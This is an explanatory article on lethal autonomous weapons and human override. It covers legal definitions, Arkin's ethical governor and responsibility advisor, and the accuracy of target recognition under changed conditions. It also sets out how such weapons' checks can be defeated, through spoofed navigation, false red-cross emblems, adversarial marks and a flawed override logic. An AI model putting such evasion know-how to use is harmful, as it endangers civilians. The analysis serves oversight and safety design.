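# Human override of lethal autonomous weapons during operation

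## Autonomous weapons and the two safeguards

An autonomous weapon is one that can identify, select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Some have been in service for decades. The radar-guided Phalanx gun defends warships automatically, and the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, detects and destroys enemy radars. A more recent example is the V2U, a Russian attack drone that Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025 as autonomous and that reportedly uses AI to pick its own targets.

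Two safeguards can keep an autonomous weapon from attacking what it should not. Engineers can build it to hold fire unless the situation meets set conditions, and its users can keep the power to intervene while it operates, which is called human override. A weapon can have both safeguards, one or neither. The first depends on sensors and software, while the second depends on a person who notices the problem, has time to act and can still send the weapon commands.

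### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The most widely used definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), which defines it as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". This covers both weapons that nobody can call back and "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators can end an engagement (one attack on one target) before the damage becomes unacceptable. A weapon therefore counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. It is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to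 update the directive, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

States have since agreed on their own description in the Geneva expert group (the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons), which adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the key paragraph in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a set of weapons and technical parts that work together and are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, resulting in loss of life. In August, the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes respect for the laws of war, had urged states not to weaken this paragraph because every later provision depends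 on it.

The most important word in the characterisation is "capable". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair stated for the record before the adoption that a system's capabilities matter, not its design purpose or primary function. The chair also distinguished groups of targets from classes of targets, much as the Pentagon does. If the people planning an attack pick out a particular formation themselves, that is a specific group. A system still meets the characterisation if they name a category and the system works out which objects belong to it. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), made a similar point more bluntly: an operator setting the parameters of a weapon's targets does not exclude the weapon from the characterisation.

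The American and Geneva texts can classify a weapon differently when it could act alone but its users do not let it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can reportedly run a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision to attack. The directive's semi-autonomous category depends on what a weapon "is intended to" engage, so that practice plausibly places the Altius there. On the Geneva chair's reading, the drone is probably autonomous unless its design prevents it from attacking without an operator's consent. For safeguards, this capability test has the advantage of covering weapons that could attack without human approval after a change of orders or settings.

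It also makes the term very broad. Sari notes that a sensor in a large military network might count as part of an autonomous weapon just because its data could be used in an attack. CSIS goes further and proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and chooses targets as a weapon system in itself. If that is right, a human may need to intervene far from the munition.

### One engagement, from detection to impact

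A hypothetical case shows where each safeguard can apply. A commander activates a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. The munition spends 30 minutes searching 40 square kilometres for air-defence radars. After activation, an ambulance stops beside one of the radars.

The commander has named a class of target and left the munition to find the individual radars, so the munition is an autonomous weapon under both definitions. A square with an area of forty square kilometres is a little over six kilometres on a side, and a vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour crosses that distance in about six minutes. What the commander knew about traffic near the radars at activation can therefore be out of date long before the half-hour is up.

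Military planners divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who favours autonomous weapons, lists them in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. In the first two steps, the munition's sensor detects a radar and locates it. A machine check can already test at this point whether the radar is inside the permitted area and whether any of the 30 minutes remain. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires that a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its users intended must break it off or obtain further input from an operator.

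While the munition tracks the radar, it can take more sensor readings, and a human who is watching can order it away. In the targeting step, the software compares the sensor data with its stored description of a target and decides whether to attack. A check for ambulances belongs in this step. If it decides against attacking, a human might order the attack anyway. During the dive, the checks can run again and a command to stop can still work until the point of no return, after which no command can prevent the weapon's effect. Assessment follows the explosion, and a mistake found then can only inform the next engagement.

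Either safeguard can fail for lack of information. A seeker that responds only to radar signals will not detect an ambulance, however good the rule about ambulances in its software, and a supervisor with no information about the scene will not notice one either. Speed weakens the second safeguard in particular, because the faster a weapon acts, the less time a person has to object. Deptula considers this speed one of the main benefits of autonomy, because a weapon that completes all six steps much faster than people can gives its side an advantage and, he argues, may shorten the war.

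### Lawful attacks and the two errors

Whether the munition should attack the radar depends first on the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, which limit how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 1977 that the United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined, sets out three basic rules on attacks:

- **Distinction.** Attackers must distinguish fighters and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former.
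- **Proportionality.** An attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that the attacker should expect from it, as a side effect, would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- **Precautions in attack.** Those who plan and carry out attacks must do what is feasible to verify their targets and to avoid or minimise civilian harm, which includes a duty to cancel or suspend an attack in certain circumstances.

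The radar is still a military objective when an ambulance is nearby. Distinction forbids an attack on the ambulance, but nobody intends one. The ambulance's presence increases the expected incidental harm, which changes the assessment under proportionality and precautions. If the radar is idle, the munition can perhaps circle for ten minutes until the ambulance leaves, and precautions then favour waiting. If the radar is guiding missiles towards a crewed aircraft, destroying it brings a much larger military advantage, and waiting endangers the crew. The munition's sensors may detect the ambulance, but they are much less likely to provide the information needed to judge the military advantage of destroying the radar at that moment.

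The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that machines cannot follow these rules, at least until researchers solve deep problems in AI and robotics. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, they add that systems built by machine learning make strange errors that a human would easily catch. Deptula replies, in effect, that people are a poor standard because they tire, panic and hate, whereas well-designed software could apply the rules consistently.

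The two sides draw opposite conclusions about loitering. Amoroso and Tamburrini count it among the features that can make a weapon less predictable and so call for more human control. Deptula argues that a longer time over the target area allows more observation and so reduces misidentifications. I think both can be right, because they are considering different periods. Watching one radar for longer helps to identify it, if the sensors are good enough. But a longer wait between activation and attack gives the situation more time to change from what the commander expected, for example if an ambulance arrives.

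An autonomous weapon can go wrong in two ways. A *wrongful fire* is an engagement that is unlawful or that strikes something the weapon's users did not mean to attack. It is close to what the directive calls an "unintended engagement", but broader, because an attack the commander intended can still be unlawful. A *wrongful hold* is a failure, caused by the machine or a human, to fire at a lawful target that the weapon or its users should have attacked. If the munition spares the radar because it mistakes a delivery van for an ambulance, and the radar then helps to shoot down an aircraft, that is a wrongful hold. The directive has no name for this error but takes it into account, explaining that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job, and does not mean "never engaging targets".

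### Levels of human control

Amoroso and Tamburrini sort the ways in which people and weapons can share the work into five levels, with small changes to a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets under the eye of a human, who can abort.
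5. A program selects and attacks targets in line with goals set at planning or activation, with no further human part.

Looser terms for these levels place the human "in", "on" or "off" the loop, meaning the cycle of decisions that leads to an attack. At levels 1 to 3 the human is in the loop, because nothing happens without a human choice. At level 4 the human is on the loop. At level 5 the human is off the loop, or "out of the loop" in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The *Defense Primer*, written for the US Congress, contrasts autonomous weapons with supervised ones. Under the directive, however, supervised weapons are one kind of autonomous weapon, so override concerns both levels 4 and 5.

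Amoroso and Tamburrini want the law to make levels 1 and 2 the default, with agreed exceptions. They would accept level 4 for defending crewed sites and vehicles, where Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome are used, and would rule out level 5.

The scale is useful, but it measures only who decides on an attack. It does not measure whether a human can stop the weapon after launch. A soldier using a Javelin anti-tank missile chooses the tank, so a human is in the loop, but once launched the missile guides itself and the soldier cannot call it back. The scale also omits limits on when a weapon will attack. Two munitions can both be at level 5 even if one attacks every radar it detects and the other holds fire whenever a vehicle it cannot classify is nearby.

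### Three features, in any combination

*Withholding by default* is a design in which the weapon fires only if every programmed condition for firing holds. If a sensor fails or the software cannot classify an object, the weapon does not fire. The best-known proposal of this kind is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a software component that blocks any attack it cannot clear against coded rules. The opposite design fires at whatever matches its target description unless a listed exception applies, such as a no-strike zone. If it is unclear whether an exception applies, the weapon fires. It would also fire at an ambulance that matched the target description if ambulances were not on the list.

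The other two features are powers that people hold. A *stop override* is a human's power to halt an engagement, or the whole weapon, after activation. A *release override* is a human's power to make the weapon fire after its own checks have blocked it from firing. This differs from the approval at level 3, where the weapon proposes an attack and waits for human consent.

None of the three implies another, and a designer can combine them freely:

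| Human powers after activation | Weapon fires unless it meets a listed exception | Weapon withholds by default |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the listed exceptions prevent an attack | The programmed conditions settle every case |
| Stop only | A human can prevent an attack the list did not foresee | An attack needs the conditions to hold and no human to object |
| Release only | A human can set aside an exception but cannot call off an attack | A human can add attacks but never prevent one |
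| Stop and release | A human can overrule the weapon in both directions | A human can overrule the weapon in both directions, and doubt otherwise means no attack |

Each feature shifts the balance between the two errors. Withholding by default should reduce wrongful fires, but it will cause some wrongful holds, because conditions strict enough to spare the ambulance will sometimes spare a radar with a harmless truck beside it. A stop override has a similar effect but depends on a person, who may save the ambulance or may misread a blurred image and call off a lawful attack. A release override can reduce wrongful holds but risks more wrongful fires, because a commander can use it to correct a munition that has mistaken a truck for an ambulance or to attack when the munition was right to hold.

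## How a weapon can be built to withhold fire

A machine check can be as simple as a clock that switches a weapon off or as elaborate as a program that compares each proposed attack with a coded version of the laws of war. Simple checks rarely malfunction, but they bear only indirectly on whether an attack is lawful. Checking an attack against the legal rules themselves requires far more information.

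### Libraries, limits and self-deactivation

A *target library* is a stored set of descriptions, such as the signals of particular radar models, and the weapon attacks only objects that match an entry. The Harpy drone works roughly this way. It searches a given area for radars that meet its preset criteria and can stay aloft for up to two and a half hours with no operator in control (Cook, *Taming Killer Robots*, 2019). A library rules out most of what the weapon might otherwise hit, but a civilian radar with a similar enough signal would also match.

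Limits on area and time confine the weapon to a place and period that its users have assessed. Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, includes both in his three-part test for meaningful human control, which covers time, geography and discernment. As a rough calculation, suppose civilian vehicles turn up beside enemy radars at a constant rate of *r* per square kilometre per hour. The expected number of arrivals over an area *A* and a time *T* is *r* × *A* × *T*, so halving both limits cuts it to a quarter. A munition that searches 40 square kilometres for 30 minutes has an exposure (*A* × *T*) of 20 square-kilometre-hours. Searching the same area for the 2.5 hours that a Harpy can fly would raise the exposure to 100.

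A time limit is hard to defeat, but a geographic limit is easier because it depends on the weapon's estimate of its own position. False navigation signals can lead a drone out of the permitted area while its software still calculates that it is inside.

A cap on the number of engagements limits how many times a weapon can repeat a mistake. If an entry in the target library is wrong, a drone with eight missiles may make the same mistake eight times, while a munition that explodes on its first target can make it only once. A cap on each weapon protects less when people launch many of them, since fifty single-use munitions with the same faulty library can still make the mistake fifty times.

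A weapon that reaches its limits may still have explosives on board. Designers can make it destroy itself or *self-deactivate*, when a part it needs, such as a battery, permanently runs out. Landmines offer a precedent. The 1996 mines protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons allows no more than 10% of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With self-deactivation as a back-up, no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. A flying munition that destroys itself may endanger people below. Designers can also trigger these mechanisms when the weapon loses contact with its operator, but an enemy could then set them off by jamming the signal.

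None of these limits would protect an ambulance that parks beside a radar within the permitted area and time, so protecting it requires a check on each attack.

### How the ethical governor works

Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built a prototype of such a check, the ethical governor, at Georgia Tech with funding from the US Army Research Office. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes it as a "bolt-on component" between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. It is named after the governor that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe bounds.

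Let *P* be the set of all responses the robot could make in a given situation, such as turning, waiting or firing. Some of these are lethal, and the lethal ones divide into a permitted set *E* and a forbidden set *U*. The permissible responses are everything in *P* that is not in *U*. When the control software proposes a response *x*, the governor's output is:

- *x* itself, if *x* is not in *U*;
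- the null response ∅, meaning no action, or else a permitted alternative, if *x* is in *U*.

The only difficult step is determining whether *x* belongs to *U*. The governor does this with two lists of constraints, prohibitions and obligations. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire), while obligations come only from the rules of engagement. Each constraint has a logical form that software can evaluate. For example, the prohibition protecting cultural property is true if the software has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

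An attack then has to pass these steps:

1. Someone must have authorised lethal force and assumed responsibility for it, and military necessity must exist.
2. The perception software must identify the target with a certainty above a threshold that the users set before the mission. If the certainty is too low, the robot can manoeuvre for a better look.
3. Every active prohibition must come out false. (Arkin and colleagues then call the set of prohibitions "satisfied".) A single true one blocks the attack.
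4. At least one obligation must come out true. An attack that no order requires does not go ahead, even if nothing forbids it.
5. A collateral-damage estimator must find a way to attack that keeps the expected civilian harm within the level allowed for that target.

If a proposed attack fails at any step, the weapon does not fire. When a constraint blocks the attack, the governor reports the constraint to the robot's planning software and to the operator, who can overrule the result in some versions. The governor recomputes the evidence each time the control software proposes an action, so it may permit an attack that it blocked a minute earlier.

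In step 5, the estimator searches for an acceptable weapon and release position. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and checks the positions from which the robot could release it. It discards any position that would violate a prohibition and keeps the one with the least expected damage and fewest casualties. It then compares the result with the target's military necessity, which the prototype rates from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 allows no collateral damage, 2 allows a low level, 3 and 4 allow a medium level, and 5 allows a high level. If the damage is too great, the estimator tries a less effective weapon, and when no weapons are left the attack fails. All the numbers in the prototype are hypothetical.

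The governor withholds fire by default in steps 2 and 4. An uncertain identification stops the attack, and so does the absence of an order, although an order as broad as "enemy convoys must be engaged" will apply whenever there is a convoy. Step 3, however, permits the attack unless the sensors detect a reason to prohibit it. The example prohibition comes out true only if there is evidence of a landmark nearby, so if the sensors miss the landmark, the attack passes this step.

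### What the simulations tested

Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for mobile robots. A simulated drone flew a fixed route with permission to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside marked kill zones. The researchers set the drone's control software to attack every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

In one scenario, loosely based on a real event, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a kill zone, and the control software proposed an attack. Because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, the prohibition applied, and the governor blocked the attack and reported why.

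In another scenario, a convoy was surrounded by a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. No prohibition applied to the convoy and an order required the attack, so the collateral-damage estimator checked possible release positions. It rejected one from which a 500-pound bomb would have damaged the hospital, then found one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The governor let the attack proceed. Whether such an attack would be lawful depends on whether those deaths would be excessive relative to the military value of destroying the convoy, and the prototype looked up its answer in a table that its designers had filled in beforehand.

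These runs show that the program applies its own rules in the right order. But the simulator gave the governor a confident and correct identification each time, so the runs did not test the perception that steps 2 and 3 depend on. Neither scenario included a sensor that missed the hospital or an enemy trying to deceive the drone. As worked cases, the runs give no error rate. The main gap is accurate discrimination between targets, which Arkin and colleagues assume but describe as "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expect machines eventually to do better than people because of more sensors, faster processing and data from many vantage points.

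The group also designed the robot to disable its own weapons in response to the harm it causes. After each attack, a component called the ethical adaptor compares the damage that the robot observes, or that others report, with the governor's estimate. Unexpected harm raises a score that the designers call "guilt", although they do not suppose that the robot feels any. The score cannot fall during a mission unless an operator intervenes. Each time the score passes a threshold, the robot loses more of its weapons, starting with the most destructive, until it can perform only tasks such as reconnaissance.

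In the test, a simulated helicopter drone predicted no civilian harm and dropped a guided bomb. Ground forces found two dead civilians, and the drone's own sensors detected a badly damaged building. The formula gives 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75. The maximum before total shutdown is 100. The 2 stands for the two deaths, and the 50 and 25 are the weights for casualties and building damage beyond what the target justified. These weights are arbitrary placeholders. The factor of 0.75 reflects the mission's middling importance. More important missions have a lower factor, so the same deaths would bring the weapons closer to shutdown on a minor patrol than on a major operation.

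Like a cap on engagements, the adaptor cannot prevent the first error but limits how often it can recur. It can also react to errors that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. It needs a damage assessment, which in this case came partly from troops on the ground. The adaptor would not help with a munition that explodes on impact, far from anyone who could report back.

### The minimally just weapon

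In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, the Australian researchers Galliott and Scholz (2018) think the governor attempts too much. They call it "maximally just" because it reasons about everything that might make an attack permissible. They argue that such complex logic creates more chances for fatal error, especially where interests conflict. They propose a "minimally just" weapon instead. It receives its target from outside, through the normal military process, then checks for a short list of things it must not strike: protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites, and people who are surrendering or out of the fight. If it unexpectedly detects one of these in the area its attack would affect, it abandons the attack.

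The proposal responds to accidents with ordinary weapons. Galliott and Scholz mention a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses, and a missile that hits a Red Cross facility. They think existing technology could prevent some of these accidents, for instance with a stored list of hospitals or a seeker that recognises the red cross. They suggest making such checks a recommended standard in the legal reviews that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons, and they want open access to the code and data so that poorer states can afford the checks.

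In the terms of the earlier table, this is a weapon that fires unless it meets a listed exception. That would be a weak safeguard on its own, but here it comes on top of a human choice of target. Added to a bomb that people were going to drop anyway, the check can only take attacks away, provided that commanders do not start to accept riskier targets because they trust it. (A bomb in mid-air cannot simply hold, of course. It has to disarm itself or come down somewhere harmless.)

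An autonomous weapon does not get the same benefit, because it selects its own targets and the short list includes no test of whether a target is lawful. The list also leaves out most civilians, such as a family in a car or a farmer with a truck, because they display no emblem. The governor could at least count them as expected casualties if its sensors had detected them.

### Recognition under changed conditions

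Both designs act on what the perception software reports. If the software labels a school bus a missile launcher with enough certainty, the governor will evaluate an attack on a missile launcher and may approve it without breaking any of its rules. How often this would happen depends on how well the software recognizes objects in conditions unlike those it was trained on.

The clearest recent measurements come from synthetic aperture radar, which builds images of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and in any weather. For decades the standard test was MSTAR, a collection of images of ten military vehicles on grass from the 1990s, on which modern networks score about 99%. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, built a harder one with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. They ran ten recognition methods on it, with these best results:

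| Test conditions | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Similar to training | 96.4% |
| Trained in simple open scenes, tested in city, factory and woodland scenes | 33.6% |
| The woodland part of that test | 27.6% |
| Trained with the radar looking down at 15°, tested at 60° | 21.3% |

The method that was most accurate under familiar conditions scored 19.5% in new scenes, where another method did better. Random guessing among 40 types would score 2.5%. A buyer who compared weapons by their scores under familiar conditions could easily choose the wrong one.

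Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, found part of the reason by training and testing a network on images with the vehicle blanked out. The network still named the right type 63.3% of the time, because it could identify the type from the background. A network trained on full images of open ground scored 96.8% on further images from the same scenes but 22.8% in new ones. Blanking out the background raised the score in new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had been lowering accuracy there.

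Shaya also tested the effect of gaps in a target library, since real libraries hold most vehicles from most angles, but not all. He trained networks on 30 vehicle types at two viewing angles and on ten others at only one of them, then tested the ten at the angle they lacked. With 45 degrees between the angles, accuracy on those ten was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when none of the 40 types had images at the test angle. Adding images of the 30 types at that angle therefore lowered accuracy on the other ten. The networks misidentified 89.5% of the images of those ten as one of the 30 better-covered types.

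Shaya describes the result as a confident identification of a different, known vehicle. If he is right, the result undermines step 2 of the governor, which works only if certainty falls when the identification is wrong. However, the experiment counted labels and gave the networks no option to answer "unknown", so it doesn't show how often a well-chosen threshold would have caught the mistakes.

These percentages are not rates of wrongful fire, because naming one model out of 40 is harder than telling a tank from a bus, and mistaking one lorry for another may not matter. But an army ambulance can share its chassis with a troop carrier, and in that case the fine distinctions matter. Larger general-purpose models may narrow the gap, but in Shaya's early tests, features from two vision-language models, used without further training, scored well below networks trained for the task.

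Other sensors have related problems. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) reports that infrared drone images differ greatly within and between collections, which makes it hard for a detector trained on one collection to work on another. Camouflage hides details even when the vehicle itself is in plain view. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) uses a test set of military vehicles under branches, netting and multispectral covers, where the main difficulty is telling similar types apart. It uses only 360 real training images, 24 for each of 15 types.

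Adapting a detector to a new region can recover some of the loss. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025), Fang, Jeon and colleagues did this and improved a standard detection score by 4 to 23% over training on the original region alone. The adaptation requires images of the new region, which an army may lack on the first day of a war.

Poor recognition does not by itself make a weapon unlawful, and Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that critics who assume it does misunderstand the principle of distinction. But the measurements still give commanders a practical reason to use the simple limits. For example, a weapon tested only on open ground can have a geographic limit that keeps it out of towns. Shaya suggests a similar rule for viewing angles. The system already has the angle of each image, so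 it can compare that angle with the nearest library entry for every candidate type and refer the case to an analyst when the gap is large. A weapon without an analyst could hold fire instead. This rule is one of the more promising checks available because it does not require better recognition.

### Missing context and false signs

Even with perfect recognition, the governor would fall short of what proportionality requires. It estimates civilian harm on the spot, but takes military advantage from a necessity rating that may have been set before the mission. A radar rated 3 at launch may warrant a 1 or a 5 ten minutes later, and the munition's own sensors are unlikely to detect the change.

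Kevin Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues in *LAWS and the Law* (2024) that following abstract rules is much more demanding than people realise, because the rules differ in kind, their terms vary in meaning, and applying them calls for "global reasoning". For example, the law protects cultural property from attack, while Arkin's coded rule forbids any attack on a target near it. Arkin's version is easier to compute and errs on the side of restraint, but the enemy could shelter beside a museum for as long as the rule was active.

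Rules about people are harder still. Human Rights Watch, whose case Cook summarises, points out that fighters in many recent wars wear no uniform, so soldiers have to identify them by their conduct, which requires judging their intentions. The minimally just weapon's short list has the same problem. A red cross has a fixed shape, but a man who drops his rifle may be surrendering or reaching for something else. Galliott and Scholz accept that some of their constraints are harder than others and expect them to improve with the technology.

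An enemy can also exploit the checks. If a painted red cross stops an attack, soldiers have a reason to paint one on an ammunition truck. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is perfidy, which Additional Protocol I forbids, and that cross-checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross could expose it. They add that their weapon responds only to unexpected protected objects, so planners who have already identified a false sign can deal with it before the attack. This is a fair answer for a fake hospital that has stood in the same place for a month, but it is much less convincing for a vehicle marked on the morning of the attack, since real ambulances also appear without notice.

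Subtle marks can also deceive recognition software. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which marks resembling ordinary wear made software classify every altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed-limit sign. Other researchers then found that a detector, which has to locate the sign in the image before naming it, recognised the altered signs every time. Galliott and Scholz attribute the first result to an unrealistic set-up that included cropping the images by hand, but they still call for more research. A false emblem protects the side that cheats by making the weapon wrongly hold fire, whereas marks that hide a real emblem can harm people in an ambulance by making the weapon wrongly fire on it.

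### The ambulance case

The loitering munition from the earlier example shows how the governor would work with the ambulance already parked beside the radar. The commander authorised the mission and accepted responsibility at activation. The radar is transmitting, so the identification is well above the threshold, and an order to engage air-defence radars creates the obligation to attack. The outcome then depends on what the sensors report about the ambulance and on how someone wrote the rule months earlier.

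| Evidence and rule | Result |
|---|---|
| The seeker detects only radar signals | No prohibition comes out true and no civilian harm appears in the estimate, so the munition attacks |
| A camera detects the ambulance, and a rule forbids attacks near medical vehicles | The munition holds, even if the radar is guiding missiles at an aircraft |
| A camera detects the ambulance, but the only medical rule covers hospitals | The crew counts as expected harm, and the necessity rating decides |
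| The software mistakes a delivery van for an ambulance, and a rule forbids attacks near medical vehicles | The munition holds without good reason |

The third row is uncomfortable because the governor permitted a strike in the convoy scenario despite a possible death in the taxi, and its arithmetic would treat an ambulance crew the same way. The estimator could also do little to reduce the harm, because the munition carries one warhead and can vary only the direction and moment of its dive.

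The governor does have the strength of repeating its checks, so if the ambulance drives off after ten minutes, the munition can attack then. Precautions favour waiting like this when the target is an idle radar.

A minimally just munition would abandon the attack if it recognised the red cross, whatever the radar was doing. It would continue if mud covered the emblem or the camera faced a side of the vehicle without one. It would not make the calculation in the third row, because it does not weigh the crew's lives against the radar.

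Designers could fix the problem in the first row by reversing the rule, so that the munition attacks only if it has positive evidence that the ground near the radar is clear. A blind or damaged sensor would then lead to a hold, as withholding by default is supposed to ensure. But this rule would severely limit when the munition could attack. A munition with only a radar seeker could never attack, and one with a camera would hold when fog or trees blocked its view or when an unidentifiable vehicle was parked nearby. An enemy could easily park such a vehicle there. Every such hold makes it more tempting to give someone the power to overrule the weapon.

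## Whether a human may overrule a refusal to fire

Suppose a munition does not attack a radar because its software has classified a vehicle beside it as an ambulance, but the commander knows from a patrol that the vehicle is a fuel truck. A release override would let the commander order the attack anyway. A stop override would not help, because it can only prevent or halt an attack. The main argument for a stop override is that people should be able to keep a machine's mistakes from killing anyone, and this does not obviously support a power to make the machine fire.

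The group that built the ethical governor designed a way to handle disagreements between operators and the system over whether to fire. The group's 2007 technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*, recommended a mechanism for advising operators of their responsibility for the robot, according to Arkin's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009). In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) developed the mechanism into a "responsibility advisor", software that informs operators of their responsibility and manages their overrides.

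### How the responsibility advisor handles disagreement

Before the mission, the advisor has the operator read every order that could require the robot to fire and accept each one individually, then review any prohibitions that have changed since training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

During the mission, a single operator can immediately stop an attack from the console. The display lists the attack orders being overridden, but nobody has to read or explain anything first. In *Ethical Robots*, published in Communications of the ACM, Arkin compares this to a big red button.

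Release takes much longer. Put together, the requirements are:

1. The display lists each prohibition that the attack would break and explains why. It adds expert opinions on similar cases if there are any, and the text of the law on request. It also warns the operator if no current order calls for the attack.
2. The operator ticks off each prohibition separately.
3. Two authorised people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, send separate coded messages in a set order.
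4. A last warning appears before the weapon can fire, so the operator has to confirm the decision again.
5. The system logs the override and immediately notifies higher authorities and lawyers, both in the US military and at international bodies.

Arkin hopes the message to the lawyers will discourage illegal attacks, though few armies seem likely to automatically report their own possible war crimes abroad. The operator has to acknowledge each violation but does not have to give evidence that the governor is wrong.

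Arkin and colleagues make it harder for a human to override a refusal to fire because a mistaken override can lead to an atrocity. They generally advise against using this override and say it may be wise to leave it out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". That overstates the protection, because the governor can still permit an attack on a radar if its sensors miss the ambulance beside it.

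Their reason for allowing release comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that a soldier or statesman may override the laws of war only in the face of an "imminent catastrophe", and must then bear the guilt. They argue that the robot should never make that choice. Once people release it, it is no longer autonomous but an extension of the soldier, and the people who released it take full responsibility.

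This reasoning does not apply to the fuel truck case. A commander who attacks a radar beside a fuel truck need not be breaking any law, because the release only corrects the software's mistake. Release can also set aside a coded rule that is stricter than the law, such as a ban on every attack near a museum. Someone breaks the law on purpose only in Walzer's emergency, and military necessity would not make that lawful. The ICRC's definition of military necessity, which Grimal and Pollard quote in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, covers only measures that the law does not otherwise prohibit. The advisor presents all three cases as violations. Operators who see that warning every time a target is near a museum may stop taking it seriously.

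The logic that combines the operator's decision with the governor's can also permit an attack that the operator meant to stop. Let *G* be true if the governor permits fire and *O* be true if the operator overrides. The weapon may fire if exactly one of them is true (an "exclusive or"), so an override reverses the governor's current decision, whichever it is. Suppose an operator stops an attack that the governor permits, so that both *G* and *O* are true and the weapon holds. Then an ambulance arrives and the governor withdraws its permission. If the override is still on, only *O* is true, and the weapon may fire.

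A designer can avoid this by giving stop (*S*) and release (*R*) separate signals:

may fire = (*G* or *R*) and not *S*

A stop then always overrides a release. A release should also expire after one engagement. Otherwise, permission to attack beside one supposed ambulance would carry over to the next.

By 2009 the group had built only part of the advisor. An experimenter posing as a new user tried the pre-mission screens in two scenarios, and the screens displayed the right orders and prohibitions. The trial did not measure whether the advice changes what people do, which is the main question about a warning system.

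### The case for release

The argument for a release override has four premises:

1. Machine checks cause wrongful holds.
2. Some wrongful holds cost the lives of soldiers or civilians.
3. Commanders bear the legal duty for attacks, so the final decision should be theirs.
4. Commanders sometimes know things that the weapon's sensors cannot detect.

The first point is hard to dispute, since recognition software makes many more mistakes in unfamiliar scenes and an enemy can use false emblems to make a weapon hold fire.

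Some wrongful refusals to fire do more harm than others. If a weapon wrongly spares a radar that is guiding missiles at a crewed aircraft, the crew may die. But if the commander has artillery in range, the refusal may only delay the strike by a few minutes. The harm is smaller still if only the robot is in danger. Arkin and colleagues argue that a robot should value civilian lives above its own survival, and *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* makes the related point that a robot can hold fire when in doubt, even where a human might rightly shoot in self-defence.

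The third premise gives less support than it seems to. A commander's duty to prevent unlawful attacks is a good reason to give the commander power to stop them. But the laws of war rarely require anyone to attack, so a commander whose munition does not fire has usually not violated them. Commanders do have a duty to protect their own troops, but that is a reason to have some effective weapon available, not necessarily this one.

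The case therefore depends mostly on the fourth argument. The patrol has seen the fuel truck up close, while the munition has only a blurred image from above. The commander may also know that the radar has just begun guiding missiles, which the munition's necessity rating, set before launch, does not reflect. But the argument works only if the commander has information that the machine lacks. A commander looking at the same blurred image has no better grounds for calling the vehicle a fuel truck, and may want to believe it is one.

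Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion needs a fifth, that people will mostly use the power when the machine is wrong.

### The case against release

Critics can reply that a release override restores the human failings that withholding fire was supposed to guard against. For example, one scenario used to test the advisor draws on video footage of an Apache helicopter attacking three insurgents who were planting a bomb. The crew killed two and wounded the third, and the pilot was then told to kill the wounded man. A weapon that could not fire on the wounded would have prevented this kind of killing, unless the people who wanted the man dead could override its refusal.

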